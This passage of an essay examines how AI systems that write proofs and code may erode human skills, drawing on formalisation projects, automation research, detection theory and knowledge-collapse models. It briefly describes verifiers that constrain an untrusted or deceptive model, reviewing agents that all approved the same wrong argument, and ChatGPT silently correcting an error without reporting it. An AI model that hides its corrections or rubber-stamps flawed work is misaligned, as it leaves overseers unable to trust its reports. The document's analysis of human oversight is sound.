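The same group had the opposite experience with another problem. GPT-5.4 quickly produced a technical construction, and within 48 hours they had a Lean proof that it worked. They write that they had a "certificate" of the theorem but did not feel that they had a proof. They then worked to understand and generalize the argument, and to trace the sources of its ideas, because the model had left out all the references. On another occasion, one of them discovered a new mechanism behind a recent proof while preparing a talk about it.

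The tools were much the same in each case, and the difference came from the work the mathematicians did themselves, such as simplifying a statement, organising a library or preparing to explain a result to others. This resembles the trials of learning with AI, where people who asked for explanations tended to do better than people who asked for finished work. The evidence has the same weakness, because the mathematicians are enthusiasts reporting on themselves, and they already knew the field well. They also report many more failures than successes. Five separate agents once approved essentially the same wrong argument.

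### Formal proofs that people can read

Lean proofs can be readable. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, calls a formal proof readable when a person can follow it as easily as the ordinary version, and wrote such a proof without help from LLMs.

Ramaekers's conjecture concerns lists of whole numbers that add up to zero, such as 1, 8 and −9. No two numbers in a list may share a factor, and no smaller group within it may add up to zero. To measure how unusual a list is, mathematicians compare its largest number, ignoring signs, with the product of the distinct primes that divide its members. Here the largest number is 9 and the primes are 2 and 3, so the "quality" of the list is

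$$\frac{\log 9}{\log(2\times 3)}\approx 1.23 .$$

The conjecture says that, for lists of any given length, only finitely many have a quality above any fixed number greater than 1. Three other mathematicians had disproved it for lists of five or more numbers, and Tan formalised their argument.

The work exposed errors in the published proof. At one point the proof needs 10y − 1 and 101 to have no common factor, where y is a large number that the authors construct. The reason they give is that 101 is prime and 10y − 1 is greater than 101. But 202 is also greater than 101, and it is a multiple of it. Tan found a value of y that the paper allows for which the claim fails:

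$$10y-1=75{,}841{,}919{,}999=101\times 750{,}910{,}099 .$$

Choosing y as a multiple of 101 repairs the step, because 10y − 1 is then one less than a multiple of 101 and cannot be divisible by it. Tan had to understand why the step failed to fix it, and recorded both the error and the repair. In Bastounis and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ChatGPT corrected the wrong factorisation of a cubic without mentioning it, so a user who looked only at the result learned nothing from the correction.

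Tan harshly criticises most LLM-written formalisations, including Anthropic's. He calls them "write-only" and says they sacrifice everything else to establishing that the theorem is true. One of his examples is a Lean disproof of the remaining case of the conjecture, lists of four numbers, which GPT-6 Astra mostly wrote. It gives the name `a` to a function that returns its input unchanged, so a reader has to look up a definition to learn that `a u` means u. It also defines quality through abstract machinery for limits, whereas Tan defines the quality of a set of lists as, roughly, the smallest number that only finitely many of them exceed, which is close to how one would say it aloud.

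His case against LLMs is less complete than his tone suggests, because the four-number disproof an AI found was correct and new. About a month later, Tan, who knew the subject, made it readable by rewriting it by hand in his own style, and added it to his library alongside the older results.

### Can understanding catch up?

That sequence is the best hope for understanding the proofs of autumn 2026. A verified proof stays valid, so people can take as long as they need to study it, with help from AI systems. Klowden and Tao expect that a request to an LLM could one day replace an author's "by standard arguments, we have". The LLM would supply the missing steps in a form that people can read and computers can check.

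Kambhamettu and colleagues tested a system of interactive proofs on 16 students. They instruct the agent that writes the Lean proof to establish facts in the same order as the written proof, name each intermediate result and use the same variable names, so that the Lean proof stays useful to a reader. The reader can then click on a step to see which earlier steps it relies on. Thirteen of the students preferred this to a written proof with a chatbot.

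It can already fail on a theorem that takes two lines, that 8 divides n² − 1 when n is odd. The written proof factors the expression as (n − 1)(n + 1), the product of two consecutive even numbers, one of which must be a multiple of 4. The generated Lean proof instead put n = 2k + 1, which gives

$$n^2-1=4k(k+1),$$

and either k or k + 1 is even. Both arguments are correct, but the system could not match their steps, so it could not use one to explain the other. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code have the same problem over 166 pages.

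Unlike a formal proof, an AI's explanation of the main idea also can't be checked by a kernel. Specialists in the field are best placed to judge it, and all the hopeful cases above depended on them. Tan had already formalised the other cases of the conjecture, and the two mathematicians who wrote the note on the zeta function had studied the paper first. If Thurston's experience with foliations is a guide, fewer people may want to specialise in a field where an AI seems to be proving everything first. His remedy was to put more effort into explaining, but he already understood the ideas he was explaining.

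The new platforms do not require this kind of knowledge. Formalisation used to be the work of a few people who knew both the mathematics and the proof assistant, but *Prove2Me* includes a tutorial for contributors that assumes expertise in neither. Someone can lend an agent to a project and help complete a major proof without learning anything about it. Mathlib still lets contributors use AI only if they disclose it and understand everything it has written, a rule Claude quotes in its assessment of the Fermat proof. By mid-2026 mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting, and at least two maintainers have to review each one before it is added.

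## Does the loss matter if the systems keep working?

Someone who lends an agent to a formalisation project and learns nothing may not have lost anything they needed. The project still gets a proof that Lean accepts. If machines can write proofs and programs and check the results, people might make better use of the years they now spend learning to write both.

People have wrongly feared this kind of loss before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, argue that a long run of false alarms should make anyone less confident about the next one. But they add that earlier tools mostly stored and passed on people's thoughts, whereas an AI agent can draw the conclusion for them.

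### Calculators

Research on calculators in schools is mostly reassuring. The two reviews that Margondai and colleagues cite found gains in skill overall. In the later review, the gains were small and came when calculators were used in both testing and teaching. An earlier review of 34 studies, *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, found benefits for computation but very little benefit for concepts.

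The losses were among pupils still learning the basics. The larger of the two reviews, by Hembree and Dessart in 1986, found that sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils in Grade 4, when they are about nine. In a later elementary school study described by Education Week (2008), calculators made no difference to pupils who knew multiplication well, but pupils who struggled with it did worse.

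The calculator analogy therefore holds best for people who have already learned a skill, or who hand over one step and keep the rest. Lean's `ring` works like a calculator. In the proof about the cubic, the author supplies the factorisation and `ring` does the algebra that confirms it, but an agent can find the factorisation too. Jackson similarly argues that adults who can't do long division manage well in everyday life, and that calculators never replaced the separate skill of estimating, but that an LLM can write a whole argument for its user.

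### Compilers

Early programmers wrote assembly code, in which each line is roughly one instruction to the machine. Compilers took over most of that work, and today most programmers could not write a useful assembly program. A few specialists still can, including people who build compilers and operating systems. Supporters of AI coding see LLMs as the next step. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) calls an LLM that turns a description into code "the ultimate compiler front-end".

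But a compiler follows fixed rules, which a programmer can look up. When Rust's compiler removed a necessary step from the released version of Bun, it applied a documented rule about `debug_assert!`, so Sumner could find the cause and correct it. An LLM has to guess what its user wanted. In Jackson's example of a social network where users see their friends' posts, an LLM will assume that friendship is mutual and that people can see their own posts, even if the specification says otherwise. These guesses are usually welcome, but programmers could not rely on a compiler that departed from their instructions.

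A checker can narrow the gap. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, argue that an LLM can serve as part of a compiler if the specification allows only one output for each input. In their language, programmers write only constraints. The LLM writes the program and proves that it meets them. It must also prove that a suitable output always exists and that any two suitable outputs are equal. If q(x, o) means that output o meets the constraints for input x, this last requirement is

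$$q(x,o_1)\ \text{and}\ q(x,o_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ o_1=o_2 .$$

Two constraints are enough to specify the largest number in a list: the result is in the list, and no entry exceeds it. For [5, 3, 7], only 7 satisfies both. If the programmer forgets the first constraint, 8 and 100 also qualify, and the proof fails.

When the proof succeeds, the generated code can behave in only one way, so programmers almost never have to read it. The code may still be very slow on some inputs, the verifier may have a bug, and the specification may be complete but wrong, like the one that sorted the shop's orders by customer name instead of date. The compiler analogy therefore holds only for what people have specified, and writing such a specification is close to programming, as Henniger and colleagues themselves acknowledge when they say the difference between the two becomes "essentially meaningless".

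### The division of labour

Programmers use databases they could not build, and number theorists cite theorems from geometry that they have never checked. Relying on others this way works because other people still have those skills, and because customers can usually compare suppliers and complain about bad work.

Division of labour is a good reason for most people to give up a skill, but not for everyone to do so. An AI system could be one more specialist to rely on, but when patients rely on surgeons, surgeons still practise surgery. If every programmer relies on the same few models, there may be no group of people who still practise programming. Anyone who argues against letting skills go therefore needs to establish which skills must survive, and in how many people.

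### The operator who never practises

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Operators who only watch lose skill through lack of practice, yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because the process is already behaving strangely. Bainbridge also warned that the operators of her time relied on what they had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have this knowledge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to AI agents and adds that users may never acquire the knowledge they need to step in.

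A software team faces the same difficulty if its agents repair every ordinary fault, because the people on call then see only the failures the agents could not handle. Watching more carefully helps little, since even highly motivated people can watch effectively for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The studies of colonoscopy and cockpit automation partly support Bainbridge, though neither concerns programming.

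The best reply comes from her own paper, where she writes that the machine should shut down a process if doing so is simple and cheap. A failed proof or an unreleased program can wait, and a team can often return to the previous version of a program that breaks. Her argument therefore applies mainly to systems that can't stop, such as hospital or payment software. For those, she recommends that operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on simulators. She adds that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice.

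### Losing the supplier

A company may also lose its AI tools because a supplier has an outage, withdraws a model or raises its prices. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. As the checker improves, extra human skill adds less while the checker is working, so the organisation chooses to pay for less staff practice.

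In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the best checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and one with the weakest finds 86.8%. When the checker first fails, the first organisation finds only 21.5% of errors, while the second finds 75.0%. The first organisation starts rebuilding its skills at once, and the gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods.

The organisation can recover some of the loss by questioning more changes. In the standard detection theory that Gan and Gan use, the share of errors found is

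$$D=\Phi(d-z),$$

where d is how well reviewers can tell faulty work from sound work, z is how suspicious a change must look before they flag it, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound changes, z is 1.645, so finding 21.5% of errors implies that d is about 0.856. If they accept 20% false alarms, z falls to 0.842 and they find 50.6%.

Retraining that starts after the systems fail comes too late to help with the first errors. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that staff lose a tenth of their remaining skill each period and that new training takes effect only in the fourth. To have enough skill after three periods of loss, the organisation must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times what it will need. Something similar happened to the accountants in Scientific American's report, who had forgotten routine tasks by the time they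 lost their software.

Unaided skill also limits what a supplier can charge. If a repair is worth $500 to a company and its own staff could do it for $300, no supplier can charge more than $300. If the staff can no longer do it, a sole supplier could charge almost $500.

The main reply to this argument is that competition between suppliers would keep the price down even if no people had the skill. A company can also sign contracts with two suppliers, or keep a publicly available model on its own computers. An outage does not undo finished work, since verified programs keep running and proved theorems stay proved. The argument is strongest if all the suppliers could fail together, for example because they depend on the same data centres.

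### Supervising the AI systems

Even if AI tools never go offline, somebody has to notice when an agent does something other than what people want. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, and that those people have the necessary competence and training. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not say how overseers should keep that competence once AI does the routine work.

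Other industries have precise rules for keeping skills current. A licensed American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

*Cognitive outsourcing and human skill atrophy*, a forum post, argues that the loss of skills could also make AI systems worse, because less skilled people will give poorer feedback to the models they help train. One commenter replies that developers can train models in mathematics and coding without any human feedback. Another says that today's AI makes so many errors that working with it is good practice in spotting them. The post's author answers that this practice will disappear as the errors become rarer.

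The strongest argument that the loss doesn't matter is that machines can do the supervising. Henniger and colleagues treat the LLM as untrusted and have a verifier reject work that fails its checks, so even a deceptive model could not change what a fully specified program computes. This requires a sound verifier and a complete specification, and most software has no such specification. Review by other agents is less dependable. In work by de Dios Pont's group, five reviewing agents once approved essentially the same wrong argument.

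AI companies have little commercial reason to preserve their customers' ability to supervise. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents of seven leading model families and found that deskilling received little attention compared with other risks. They suggest that companies prioritize harms that are regulated and easy to identify in a single output, and deskilling is neither.

### Asking for the wrong thing

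A checker cannot detect a shop's requirement that orders be sorted by date if nobody wrote it down. Jackson adds that errors of omission are hard to check because there is nothing written to examine. His students insisted that their course framework lacked certain features, although a web search would have found them in its documentation.

Agents can catch some of these mistakes by comparing each specification with its English description, as they did in the CLEVER benchmark. But they could not have checked the description against something its author wanted but never expressed.

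A better reply is that the person who notices the shop's mistake needs to know how the warehouse works, but not how to program. This argument therefore does little to justify teaching everyone to code. Every project still needs somebody who knows what the result is for and can state that purpose precisely. Whether people can learn to write precise specifications without first learning to program is unknown.

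### The stock of shared knowledge

A programmer who spends an afternoon fixing a bug in an unfamiliar library may afterwards post the explanation on a public site such as Stack Overflow. If an AI fixes the bug, nobody writes the post. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens when a whole community relies on AI in this way. In their model, people need general knowledge to use advice about their own case, and they add to that knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. An AI that gives good specific advice gives people less reason to work through those problems themselves.

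Let X be the community's stock of general knowledge, I the number of people who share it and e the effort each one makes. With λ for how much effort adds and τ for what AI systems add by themselves, the stock changes according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{X_t+\lambda I e_t+\tau}+\Sigma^2 .$$

The last term, Σ², measures how quickly knowledge goes out of date. In the basic model, τ is zero. If Σ² = 1 and people stop making any effort, a stock of 1 falls to ½, then ⅓, then ¼, and so on toward zero. If τ = 1, it settles at about 0.62. Acemoglu and colleagues name formal proof checking as a field where AI can create real novelty, so in mathematics the model predicts a smaller stock but not a complete collapse.

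Collapse also requires that a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduce effort by more than 4%. If people respond less strongly than that, better AI advice shrinks the stock without destroying it. The model is purely theoretical, and nobody has measured how strongly people respond. Kallel and El Louadi point out that doctors and engineers may keep up their effort because of licensing rules and legal liability.

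The best evidence for the mechanism is that questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved into private chats, where researchers can't see it. They also object that AI adds to general knowledge in fields beyond formal proof, such as protein structure. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so older members never teach younger ones.

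The model supports a drastic remedy, which the MIT Stone Center summarises as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically infeasible because no company wants to make its own product worse. They prefer improving how people share knowledge, which always helps in the model. In mathematics, this would include explaining the new proofs, since a proof that nobody has understood does not help anyone interpret the next one.

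### The worth of the work

Some people value proving theorems or writing programs for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process back to manual. She thought skill also gave workers status and the confidence that they could take over from the automation, and that without it their job was boring but carried a lot of responsibility.

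In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 49 of 198 developers said that agents had made coding more fun but the job less satisfying. Someone can enjoy getting results quickly and still feel less proud of them.

People can still prove theorems and write programs for pleasure, just as they still play chess decades after computers became better at it. But chess was already a game, and few people could spend years on a hard theorem without a university to pay them. Employers have no duty to preserve enjoyable work, so losing it gives them a weaker reason to act than a risk of system failure does. It does give individuals a good reason to keep doing some of the work themselves.

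### Who would have to keep which skills

Each argument would justify preserving different competences, in different numbers of people, and an observation could count decisively against each of its factual claims.

| Argument | Competences required | In how many people | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over in an emergency | Reading, finding faults, producing a repair | A few on call for each system that cannot stop | In surprise drills without AI, teams that have delegated for years repair unfamiliar faults as well as other teams |
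| Losing the supplier | Reading, finding faults, producing routine work | Enough in each organisation to last until it can switch | During real outages, dependent teams lose little or switch within hours |
| Supervising AI systems | Reading, finding faults, judging plausibility | Relatively few, but independent of the AI's developer | With AI help, people untrained in the field find planted faults as often as experts do |
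| Asking for the wrong thing | Stating what is wanted, judging plausibility | At least one on every project | Given a rough request, AI systems uncover missing requirements as reliably as experienced people do |
| The stock of knowledge | Producing, explaining | No fixed number, since the model counts total effort | Where AI use is heavy, people contribute less for years but AI advice on new problems stays good |
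| The worth of the work | Producing, explaining | Everyone who values it | People who delegate for years are as satisfied as before (the value itself is not open to refutation) |

Most of these arguments require only that a minority keep the skills, but someone still has to train that minority. Supervisors mainly need to find faults, and it is an open question whether they must first learn to produce the work themselves. In the Trio trial, people who had worked without AI had their largest lead on debugging questions, which suggests that writing code helps. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than ordinary clinical training. If exercises built around planted faults work as well for code and proofs, a society could train its supervisors without having them do the routine work. If they don't, every future supervisor will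 need to spend some years writing programs or proofs that an AI could write faster.
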